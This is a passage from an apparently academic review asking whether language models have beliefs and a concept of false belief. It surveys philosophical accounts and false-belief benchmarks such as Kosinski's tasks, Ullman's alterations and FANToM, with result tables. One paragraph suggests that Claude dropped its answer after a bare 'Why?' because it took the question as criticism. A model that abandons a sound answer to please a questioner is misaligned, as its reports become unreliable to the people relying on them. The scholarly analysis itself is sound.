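Much recent work on model belief omits Davidson's condition, even when it draws on him. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein apply interpretationism, the theory that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. They name Davidson as a leading interpretationist, but the theory as they state it does not require a believer to interpret anyone else.

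In Goldstein and Levinstein's view, belief requires dispositions to act as well as internal representations, and the evidence that language models have such dispositions is mixed. Coding agents, models that write, run and correct programs over many steps, behave much as if they had beliefs about the code and a plan for changing it. But users set the agents' goals, and the agents Goldstein and Levinstein discuss start each session with no memory of the last. A small change to a prompt can also change what a model does, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious objection. One possible answer is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs.

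Goldstein and Levinstein also consider a weaker condition than Davidson's, which the philosopher Grace Helton has defended: one has a belief only if one can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Training has ended by the time people use a model, but they argue that the model can still revise what it takes to be true within a conversation. A system could do this without understanding that beliefs can be false.

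A model that failed every false-belief test might still find and fix a bug in a program, so on this account it could have beliefs about the program. It would probably do worse at tasks that depend on other people's false beliefs, such as bluffing in a game. Its behaviour would then give less support for attributing beliefs to it, but still some.

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means being disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. Likewise, believing something means having the right pattern of dispositions. For humans, the pattern includes conscious experiences such as feeling surprised. Because nobody knows whether machines are conscious, Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the behaviour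 and the processing that supports it.

A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, relies on it when answering related questions, and rarely denies it or claims not to know. It must also draw the obvious conclusions and keep its answers fairly stable unless it gets new evidence. Schwitzgebel thought that the models of March 2025 met this standard for widely known facts but not in general. ChatGPT 4.5 gave different answers about whether waffles are better than eggs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes gave the wrong answer when he asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Later models may be steadier, so these examples are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

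None of these conditions concerns other minds. A model that failed every false-belief test could still have the belief* about Paris, and even a belief* about Sally. If it always said that she would look in the box, and drew the conclusions that follow from this, it would have a stable but mistaken belief* about where she will look. If its answers varied with the wording, it would have no belief* about where she will look. Schwitzgebel also imagines moving a nursing robot's pills while it is away, so that it goes to the wrong drawer. People would naturally say that it falsely believes the pills are there, without asking whether it could attribute such a mistake to anyone else.

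A third approach looks inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for an internal tag that marks sentences as true or false and helps to determine what the model writes. Researchers search for such a tag with a probe, a small separate program that they train to read it from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text. Herrmann and Levinstein set four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

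- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right on subjects where one would expect the model to know the truth.
- **Coherence:** a sentence and its negation get opposite tags, and two sentences with the same meaning get the same one.
- **Uniformity:** the same method reads the tags on different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tags, so that changing them changes its answers in the expected way.

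A probe can accurately separate true sentences from false ones without detecting truth itself. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did this, but their test sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original sentences. The same year, Marks and Tegmark found that altering a model's supposed truth tags affected its answers, but the tags seemed to work differently for positive and negated statements about cities. These experiments used models from 2023 or earlier. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs.

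If a model failed every false-belief test, researchers could still apply all four criteria to its representations of cities and numbers. Its failures would count against it only on the subject of what people think. Its tags there would often be wrong, which would lower its accuracy, and its uniformity might also be lower if the probe could not read those tags at all. Even a model that met every criterion might not satisfy Davidson, because it could mark sentences as true without understanding that they might be false.

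If any of these accounts is right, researchers can avoid the circle that Davidson's view creates. They can establish that a model has beliefs about cities or computer code without first showing that it has the concept of belief. They can then ask, as psychologists do with children, whether it also has beliefs about beliefs.

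## The view that passing controlled false-belief tests is evidence of the concept

Suppose a four-year-old says that Sally will look in the basket, and that she would have looked in the box if she had watched Anne move the marble. Most psychologists would conclude that the child understands false belief. A language model can give the same two answers. The parity argument is that anyone who counts these answers as evidence of the concept in the child must also count them as evidence in the model, unless they can name a relevant difference between the two.

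Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a general version of this argument. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined a lifelong pen-pal you have never met. You could infer from the letters alone that the pen-pal had a mind. Harnad thought that if a machine could write the same letters, it would be arbitrary to deny that it had a mind just because it was a machine. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that it is reasonable to start by attributing states such as beliefs to chatbots, and to stop if evidence turns up against it. They are more cautious about consciousness, which they think requires more of a system.

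A sceptic therefore needs a better reason for doubt than the fact that the model is a machine. One good reason would be that a model can reach the right answers without having the concept, by a method that a child cannot use.

### Kosinski's forty tasks

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave 11 language models 40 new false-belief tasks, half unexpected-contents and half unexpected-transfer. PNAS published the study in 2024, and much of the later debate starts from it.

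In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label but does not look inside. The model then completes two sentences. In the first, Sam opens the bag and sees that it is full of ___, which tests whether the completion matches the bag's contents. In the second, she phones a friend to say that she has just found a bag full of ___, which tests whether the completion reflects her false belief. Kosinski generated each completion 1,000 times to see how often each word came up. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed the first sentence with "popcorn" and the second with "chocolate" every time.

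Each task also had three true-belief controls. Kosinski then swapped the popcorn and the chocolate in all four stories, to catch a model that simply preferred one of the words. These are GPT-4's completions of the sentence about Sam's belief in five of the eight versions:

| Version of the story | What Sam should think is in the bag | GPT-4's completions |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn in a bag labelled "chocolate"; Sam does not look inside | Chocolate | "chocolate" 100% |
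| The same bag, but Sam looks inside before she reads the label | Popcorn | "popcorn" 88.5%, "chocolate" 11.5% |
| The label correctly says "popcorn" | Popcorn | "popcorn" 99.7% |
| A cousin tells Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | Popcorn | "popcorn" 99.6% |
| Chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn"; Sam does not look inside | Popcorn | "popcorn" 100% |

The model was least consistent when Sam had looked inside. In about one in nine completions, she told her friend she had found chocolate, even though she had just seen popcorn. The model still passed this case because Kosinski scored the models at the setting that makes their output least random.

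He also gave GPT-4 the original story one sentence at a time. Before the first sentence, GPT-4 usually had Sam find a bag full of money. After the sentence about the popcorn, it nearly always had her report popcorn. The probability of "chocolate" rose once GPT-4 had read about the label, and reached about 100% when it read that Sam did not look inside.

A model solved a task only if it completed both sentences correctly in all eight versions, which makes 16 correct answers. A model that guessed between two words each time would solve a task with probability

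(1/2)^16 = 1/65,536

A model that followed the story perfectly and guessed only about Sam's belief would need eight correct guesses to solve a task, which has a probability of (1/2)^8, or 1 in 256. Over 40 tasks, it would solve about 0.16 on average. A model that always gave the answer for a mistaken character would solve none.

GPT-4 solved 30 of the 40 tasks (75%), including 90% of the contents tasks and 60% of the transfer tasks. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) and ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023), each solved 20%. Without the controls, GPT-3-davinci-003 would have solved 60%.

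Kosinski compared GPT-4's score of 75% with that of six-year-olds, but the comparison is loose. GPT-4 had to get 16 answers right to earn a point, while the children in the pooled studies he drew on did not. The curve that Wellman and colleagues fitted to those studies also reaches 75% before age five.

The 16 answers rule out guessing and fixed habits, but a program could still pass all eight popcorn stories with the single rule that Sam believes the label unless she has looked inside the bag or been told what it holds. It would need another rule for the transfer tasks, and Kosinski takes the 0.98 correlation between the models' scores on the two kinds of task as a sign that a single ability produces both. However, the 11 models ranged from GPT-1, released in 2018, to GPT-4, and the weaker ones scored zero on everything. Scores on almost any two language tests would rise together across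 such a range.

Kosinski thinks that memory and superficial language patterns probably explain some of the correct answers, and that tracking characters' mental states may explain others. To argue that a machine could have theory of mind, he imagines replacing every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain with a small room, where a clerk follows instructions to do what the neuron did. No clerk understands Chinese, but Kosinski thinks the whole brain still would. If one starts with a single room and adds more until the brain is complete, theory of mind must appear at some point. He leaves readers to decide whether it appears before, with or after the ability to pass false-belief tasks. The thought experiment is a good reply to the claim that no machine could have the concept of belief, but it gives no reason to think that the concept appears when a network starts to pass these tasks.

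### Comparisons with adults

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) compared language models with adults who took the same tests. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in April 2023 and LLaMA2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, that autumn, running 15 separate sessions for each test. The models and the people all scored at or near the maximum on false belief. On the newly written stories, five of 51 people made one mistake each, usually by giving an answer such as "in the room" that could refer to either location.

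This result is weaker evidence than Kosinski's because the control was easier. In the true-belief stories, the second character moved a different object and left the first one where it was. The right answer was therefore the starting place in both kinds of story, so a model that always named it would have scored 100%.

Strachan and colleagues also ran a test on which a high score can mislead. In one of its stories, Jill has just bought curtains for her new house, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer to such questions was always no, so a model could score well by always answering no. LLaMA2-70B did better than the human participants, and GPT-4 did much worse.

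The team then wrote stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker did know, and others in which it gave no hint either way. People gave different answers to the two versions, and so did GPT-4, but LLaMA2-70B, which had outscored GPT-4 on the earlier test, did not reliably distinguish between them. Its excellent earlier score had probably come from a tendency to say that people don't know things. GPT-4 had lost points on that test by replying that the story did not give enough information, but when the researchers asked which was more likely, it was right every time.

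### Results from 2025 and 2026

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, tested whether older models could follow nested mental states, as in "I think that you believe that she knows". GPT-4 matched adults overall and outperformed them on inferences with six levels.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used newer models, including the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which is itself well behind the models of late 2026. They replaced stories with games in which a model had to use its view of an opponent to choose its moves. In one game, the player was an employee who decided whether to work or shirk, while an employer decided whether to inspect. The employer was a program that adapted to what the player seemed to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as the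 67 people who played. GPT-4.1 earned less, but caught up when the researchers told it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. In a second game, based on rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 did better than people by adjusting to opponents that reasoned to different depths.

Success in these games is harder to explain as recognizing a familiar plot, but it does not require the concept of belief. A player can do well by predicting the opponent's moves without attributing to the opponent a belief that might be false. The predictions may not even need to be good. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned far more when it had to predict the employer's move first, although its predictions were less accurate than chance.

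### How much a pass shows in a child

A premise of the parity argument is that passing is good evidence that a child has the concept of belief, and some psychologists doubt this. In 2000, Paul Bloom and Tim German urged their colleagues to stop using the false-belief task as a test of theory of mind. They argued that passing it takes abilities other than theory of mind, and that theory of mind involves much more than passing it.

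Later work supports their point about other abilities. In *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021), Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues argue that the task requires children to overcome the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to let one's own knowledge bias one's judgement of what a less informed person thinks. They tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger ones passed as often as the older ones when the task did not require this.

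Demands such as setting aside one's own perspective explain why a child who has the concept of belief might fail a false-belief test, so they give little reason to distrust a pass. These demands may be lower for a model. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a model has no perspective of its own to set aside when it says where a character will look. The model would still have to work out where the character thinks the object is, so the task could be easier for it and still be a meaningful test.

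Bloom and German's other point is more of a problem for parity. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, note that children who pass the false-belief task also begin to succeed at other tasks that require an understanding of misrepresentation. Psychologists can therefore treat a pass as a sign of a wider ability. They can treat a model's pass the same way only if the model also succeeds at a similar range of tasks, which a false-belief score alone cannot establish.

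Children's results on the true-belief control raise a different doubt. Children under four usually pass the control and fail the false-belief story. From about four, many pass the false-belief story but fail the control, saying that a character who watched the move will look in the old place. They pass the control again only at around eight to ten. Fabricius, whose three-box experiments suggested that young children just expect an uninformed person to go wrong, explains these failures similarly. In most controls, the character watches the move, leaves, and comes back unable to see the object. A child who reasons "she can't see it, so she will get it wrong" therefore names the old place. If Fabricius is right, five-year-olds pass the standard task without the concept of belief.

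Schidelko and Rakoczy think the question itself misleads children. Everyone present has seen the object move, so a child who hears "Where will she look?" may suspect a trick. They tested 165 children aged four to seven. In the most informative version, one character had watched the move and then left for a while, and another had missed it. Asking about each character made sense because only one was mistaken. A child using Fabricius's rule would say that both would look in the wrong place, and so would get only one answer right, but the children did well on both questions.

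Fabricius replied in 2026 that the older children had raised the average, and that the four-and-a-half-year-olds were right only 55% of the time, no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answer that he included children who had failed an initial false-belief test, whose results are therefore irrelevant. Among those who passed it, every age group was right at least 75% of the time. This favours the view that children have the concept from about four. But the researchers had not explained the importance of this version when they registered their predictions, so the result needs to be replicated.

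The dispute affects how to interpret the models' scores. In one of Kosinski's controls, John watches Mark move a cat, goes to work and comes home later. Many children of five and six fail this kind of control, so children of that age might solve few of his transfer tasks. Holding models and children to the same standard also helps models that do well on false-belief stories and badly on the controls, as the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model did when the last sentence said what the character "thinks". If a confusing question can excuse children's failures on the controls, researchers can't dismiss the model for the same pattern without checking whether a similar excuse applies. They could check by giving it the story with two characters.

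### What a pass is worth when a model has read the stories

A pass supports the claim that something has the concept only so far as something without the concept would have failed. Suppose that 80% of children with the concept pass a test, and 20% of those without it. If a child was as likely as not to have the concept beforehand, a pass raises the probability that she has it to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

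A model has read far more stories about mistaken people than any child has heard. Suppose that this would let a model without the concept pass 60% of the time. The same pass then raises the probability from 50% to only

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

These figures are invented, but they show how someone could accept the parity argument and still learn less from a model's pass than from a child's. The tester's expectations before the test may also differ. Nearly all children grow up to have the concept, so a tester already has reason to expect it in a four-year-old, but there is no comparable record for models.

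Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise this worry in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter to PNAS about Kosinski's study. Because scores rose so suddenly, they suspect that developers trained the newer models to solve false-belief tasks. They add that even without such training, a model learns from text and feedback produced by people who have theory of mind, so it might pass by recognising patterns in what those people write. They think it premature to say that models have theory of mind until researchers have ruled out simpler explanations, though they do not deny that models could have it.

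Several tests have been proposed to find out whether models pass false-belief tasks by learning the pattern of the task. One is to make the container transparent, so that the character can see what it holds. A model relying on the pattern would probably still say that she was mistaken. Another is to train an older model on false-belief tasks. A large improvement would show that patterns in the training text can account for success.

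Neither result would settle whether a model has the concept of belief. Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people stories with changes of this kind, devised by the psychologist Tomer Ullman, and people failed half of the stories too. An older model that improved after training might have learned a pattern, but it might also have learned the concept from examples. Kosinski had already accepted in his paper that models have read many similar stories. He thinks they could acquire theory of mind this way, as children partly do. He also argued that a model could not simply repeat a remembered answer, because it would have to adapt the answer to each control.

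Pang and colleagues argue more convincingly for tasks with radically different patterns. The popcorn bag story is new, but it has the same plot as the crayon box story, and a model that had learned this kind of plot could pass all eight versions. A model without the concept of belief would be less likely to pass a test that did not resemble the published ones, so passing such a test would be stronger evidence of the concept.

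Some sceptics think models can't have the concept of belief because a system that only predicts the next token can't understand anything. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that such claims need further justification. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that a model may predict the next word by reasoning, for instance when it completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". Token prediction also explains any output equally well, including a wrong answer about Sally, so it doesn't help predict what the model will do next. The claim that a model understands false belief can be tested, for example by checking whether the model copes with new kinds of story.

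*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* uses models' results to measure what the statistics of language can explain. If the probabilities that a model gives to words fully accounted for people's answers to false-belief stories, that would suggest that people could in principle learn theory of mind from language alone. If people can learn the concept of belief that way, a model might too. A sceptic therefore has to show more than that a model passes by using the statistics of language. They have to show that it learned a substitute for the concept from them.

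### Whether a model's answers mean anything

A more radical objection is that the model has not answered the question at all. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention determines whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. These intentions need not be conscious, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have them even in a minimal form. In their view, people read meaning into a model's output, as they might into an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence.

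One reason Hattiangadi and Schoubye give is that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever kind of bat the text is about, but this is true only at the first step. As Pang and colleagues explain, a model processes each vector in the context of the ones around it, so the numbers it computes for "bat" in a sentence about caves can differ from those in a sentence about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that any set of numbers can still be interpreted in countless ways. But so can the activity in someone's neurons, and they do not conclude that people's words are meaningless.

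They also imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the community's text were identical to English text, a model trained on it would turn out the same, and from this they infer that the model is not sensitive to what words mean. But it is hard to see how the text could be identical. People write "the marble is in the basket" partly because of where marbles are, and would write something else if the words meant something else.

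A few months earlier, Grzankowski and colleagues answered a related argument by the linguist Emily Bender and others, who held that a model's text can't express any communicative intent because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. They replied that a model may well learn to represent people's intentions, either because this helps it predict what they write or because post-training rewards responses that people prefer. They added that nobody knows enough about minds to say which kind of history understanding requires. Their reply shows that Bender's conclusion does not follow from how developers train models, but it does not establish that any model has the intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

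The parity argument can hold without those intentions, because an output may be evidence even if it means nothing. Researchers use how long an infant looks at a box to study what she expects, even though she isn't saying anything by looking. They could treat a model's answer of "basket" the same way, as an event that depends on what Sally saw, and ask what inside the model produces it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still deny that the cause is a belief about Sally, but that would be a claim about what happens inside models, which researchers can investigate by examining and altering the activations.

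## The view that models pass by shallow cues, and what altered stories show

Researchers can test how a model reaches its answers by changing the story and checking whether the answers change as they should. If Sam's popcorn bag becomes transparent, for example, a model that relies on a shallow cue, such as the familiar plot of the misleading label, will probably still say that she expects chocolate. In 2023 several researchers made such changes, and the leading models failed. The researchers concluded that the models had passed the original stories without theory of mind.

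### Ullman's eight alterations

The first version of Kosinski's study, posted in February 2023, contained only false-belief stories, with no controls, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered two of these stories in four ways each. One was about Sam's bag of popcorn, labeled "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. After each alteration, the person in question no longer has any reason to make the original mistake. Ullman argued that anything with theory of mind should handle such changes.

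GPT-3.5 completed two sentences about each story, one of them about what the character believes. In the story about the bag, the other sentence was about what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted to have found the bag. In the story about the cat, it was about where the character will look for the cat.

| Alteration | Wrong answer | Its probability in the sentence about belief | Its probability in the other sentence |
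|---|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Chocolate | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | Chocolate | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn, and she believes it | Chocolate | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Chocolate | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's two containers are transparent | First container | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the basket, then on the box, and John looks around the room | Basket | 97% | 74% |
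| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | Basket | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Basket | 99% | 54% |

The wrong answer was more probable in 15 of the 16 sentences, and it was always more probable after "believes" or "thinks" than in the other sentence. The right answer was more probable only in the sentence about what Sam loves eating when the bag is transparent, where "popcorn" had a probability of 58%. An earlier version of the paper reported "chocolate" there too, and Ullman traced the difference to an extra space between two sentences of the story.

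Ullman argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. He imagines a machine that gets a hundred easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be 99%, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned a general method.

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered stories, but thought a sceptic could still doubt that they had theory of mind. People judge minds partly by what they know about the process behind the behaviour. A recorded voice that says "have a nice day" when a sensor detects a customer is not being friendly, and it is not rude to ignore it. Ullman does not object in principle to the idea that a machine could have theory of mind. He recommends starting from doubt because people readily see minds where there are none.

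### Shapira and colleagues' larger test

In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) expanded Ullman's alterations into a set of 183 questions about 40 stories. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 97.5% of the original transfer stories. It scored 83.3% when someone had told the character about the move, 68.8% when the question was about the person who had moved the object, and 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on them instead of in them.

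Guessing between two places would have produced about 50%, so GPT-4 was probably following a pattern that led it to the wrong answer. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did better on these two alterations, with 66.7% and 71.4%. But a model that tends to name the place where the object really is will get these stories right without considering anyone's beliefs, so the higher scores need not mean that text-davinci-002 understood more.

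One of ChatGPT's explanations shows how strong the pattern could be. Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B. Nothing in the story suggests that Natalie has left the room, but ChatGPT said that she would look in box A because she had not witnessed the move.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that such a pattern might arise because people seldom write down the obvious. Stories about someone who correctly believes that a clear bag of popcorn holds popcorn are therefore rare. Post-training may also contribute by making models treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label that the character cannot read.

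By their strict standard, a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have the ability in general, and a model that passes one may still lack it. They tested 15 models on six sets of tasks, and no model did well on all six.

Discussions of language models still refer to this work. For example, the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites Ullman's altered stories. But the results come from tests of models that are now more than three years old.

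### What people score on the altered stories

Neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues gave the altered stories to people. When Strachan and colleagues did, the adults failed half of them. Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, point out that the GPT models still did significantly worse than people.

By Shapira and colleagues' standard, many of those adults would lack theory of mind, which nobody believes. A failure is strong evidence that something lacks the concept of belief only if things that have the concept rarely fail. Suppose that a model is as likely as not to have it, and that a model without it would fail an altered story 90% of the time. If those with the concept fail only 5% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to

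0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 5%

If they fail half the time, the probability falls only to

0.50 / (0.50 + 0.90) ≈ 36%

These figures are illustrative. Further failures would lower the probability more, but by less than one might expect, because several failures can have the same cause. For example, a model that overlooks transparency will fail every story about a glass box.

Strachan and colleagues offer two explanations that could apply to both people and models. The test-taker may stick to the familiar script and not update the character's belief, or may fail to take in a physical fact such as transparency.

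### What GPT-4 missed about the transparent container

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to separate these explanations by adding one piece of information at a time. In one of their stories, a transparent container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted to have found the container. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

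The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 14 such stories 20 times each and was right 20% of the time. Adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference, so GPT-4 probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the word "transparent". Adding that Anna looks at the container raised the score to 40%. When the story said that she looks at it and recognises what is inside, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time.

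The last addition nearly gives the answer away. It might also have helped just by mentioning the contents again after the label. To check this, Pi and colleagues changed "recognizes" to "visualizes", which mentions the contents just as late but doesn't say that Anna knows what they are. The score fell to 56%, so GPT-4 did use the information that Anna knew the contents, but it often failed to infer this from the fact that she had looked.

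Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 did more than match patterns, but that its theory of mind was not robust. They count the inference GPT-4 failed to make as part of theory of mind, which seems right for the robust concept of belief. Someone with that concept knows what would make a belief false, and could hardly know this about Anna's belief without knowing what people learn by looking. It is therefore hard to attribute the failure to a poor grasp of physics alone. GPT-4 may have known that light passes through the container and still not worked out what Anna would know.

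Newer models also have trouble judging what other people perceive. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models multiple-choice questions on 46 kinds of task in *CogToM*. The newest models, such as GPT-5.1 from late 2025, scored above 80% overall. Scores on well-established tasks clustered between 90% and 100%, but the median on questions about what someone else perceives was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer with only a letter and no reasoning, so these scores may understate what a reasoning model can do.

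### Reading more into the story than the tester intended

A model may also give the wrong answer because it interprets the story differently from how the test designers intended. Hu and colleagues point out that people expect a speaker to mention things for a reason. A child who watches dolls act out a scene can ignore a label on a bag, but in a written story the writer has chosen to mention the label, which suggests it matters.

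They cite one of Shapira and colleagues' stories, in which a hard drive holds audio files but is "confusingly" labeled as holding video. An engineer reads the label after her boss tells her to ignore it. The word "confusingly" may already lead a reader to expect someone in the story to be confused.

This makes some mistakes understandable, but the answers are still wrong. If Sam can see popcorn through the bag, the label gives her no good reason to think the bag holds chocolate, however prominently the story mentions the label. The explanation works better for stories that leave the answer open, which is a problem with some of the tests on newer models.

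### Reasoning models on new alterations

Ullman's stories are public, so a newer model might pass because its training data included them. For *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories on the same principles. They tested GPT-5 (August 2025), DeepSeek R1 (January 2025), xAI's Grok 3 mini (2025) and a version of Anthropic's Claude, which they ran with reasoning on and then off.

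The scores cover seven alterations, with two questions about each. A right answer with correct reasoning earned one point, and an answer that came close, or that the model later corrected, earned half a point. In two of the alterations, a character comes back to a room where someone has moved an object, and the object is in plain view. The models did far worse on these:

| Model | Ten questions on the other five alterations | Four questions about an object in plain view |
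|---|---|---|
| Claude, with reasoning | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 |
| Claude, without reasoning | 7 | 0 |

The other five alterations included a see-through shoebox with a misleading label, which every reasoning model handled well. These models also did well on most of the alterations that GPT-3.5 failed in 2023.

In one of the stories the models failed, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school. Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room, and the models are asked where he will look for the flower. The expected answer is the suitcase, because he can see the flower there, but every model named the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the change is trivial only for someone who can picture the scene.

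The wording could also explain the answer. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room before the question is asked. In the new version, Adu only walks in, and the story adds that he does not know what happened while he was away. A reader could think the question is about Adu's first move, which might well be towards the chest. De Haan and colleagues did not give the story to people, so nobody knows how many people would also answer "chest".

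Claude does not seem to have chosen its answer for that reason. The summary of its reasoning described the story as "a classic false belief task" and did not mention whether Adu could see the flower. Claude may therefore have reached a defensible answer through a shallow cue. This evidence is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer.

De Haan and colleagues interpret the improvement as a gain in robustness. They think reasoning models more reliably find solutions that were already within reach, and have not acquired a new way of reasoning about minds. They draw on a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that reasoning training made models more efficient at finding answers their base models could already produce.

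De Haan and colleagues also give an example from Claude without reasoning. Jake puts toys in a shoebox and writes "nike shoes" on the label himself. Claude said that Jake believed the box contained shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", Claude changed its answer to toys and explained that Jake knew his own label was wrong. The researchers think that Claude could solve the problem all along but at first failed to find the right way to do it.

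But Claude began its second reply with "You're right to question this!", so it may have taken the question as a sign that its answer was wrong. One could check this by asking "Why?" after right answers, to see whether the model abandons those too. The study also has few questions, and Claude without reasoning is still a post-trained chatbot, not a base model. De Haan and colleagues accept that they cannot say how large the effect of reasoning is.

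Models can become more robust without reasoning training. *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?* (Babarczy, Lukacs and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on stories about characters' beliefs, intentions and emotions. Earlier and smaller models did worse when the stories contained fewer clues, and some also did worse when the stories included irrelevant details. GPT-4o, a 2024 model that does not reason at length before answering, did about as well as people even on the hardest versions.

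### Conversations that people join and leave

In late 2023, Kim and colleagues published FANToM, a test that replaces the short story with a conversation. People come and go while the others talk, so some of them miss what the others learn. The model reads the whole conversation and answers several questions about the same piece of information: what a given person believes about it, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to it. On the strictest score, a model gets credit for a set of questions only if it answers all of them correctly. GPT-4 scored highest of the models in the original study, at 12.3%, while graduate students scored 87.5%.

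Models scored much higher in a 2026 rerun. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The rerun used only 174 of the 870 sets, though it kept the original mix of difficulty and length. The margin of error on GPT-5.5's score is about seven points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the students.

The comparison is imprecise for other reasons too. The original study graded answers with fixed rules and a measure of text similarity, while the rerun used another language model, GPT-5.4 nano. The students were graded only by the original method, because their score comes from the original study. A strict score also magnifies small weaknesses. If a model had a 94% chance of answering each of six questions correctly, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all six right only 69% of the time.

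Some of the mistakes look like real failures to track who knows what. In one conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard the story. GPT-5.5 made a different kind of mistake, leaving people off a list of those who knew something unless they had explicitly shown that they knew it, even when they had been present. This may reflect caution about whom to list more than confusion about belief.

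At least one answer in the key is disputable. Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina arrives, and Collin greets Nina as Elena. According to the key, Collin believes that Nina doesn't know about the tradition, because she was absent. A model answered that he believes she knows, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. The model's answer is at least as good as the key's, and it depends on attributing a false belief to Collin.

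The models did better when they had to choose between two descriptions of a person's belief than when they had to list everyone who knew something. People scored about the same on every kind of question, as if they worked out once who knew what and used that for every answer. A model that did this would presumably be just as consistent, unless it found making lists hard for some other reason.

### Changing a belief on weak evidence

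Ullman's characters had good evidence, and the models ignored it. *MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models also make the opposite mistake of treating weak evidence as enough to change a character's belief. For example, Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should conclude that it contains almond milk if the foam tastes of almonds, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby.

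The test has 2,415 written items of this kind. One question asks whether the evidence should change the character's belief, and another asks what she now believes. Three graduate students were right about 94% of the time on each. The best model on the first question was MiniMax-M2.5 (2026), with 86%, and the best on the second was Kimi K2 Thinking (late 2025), with 75%.

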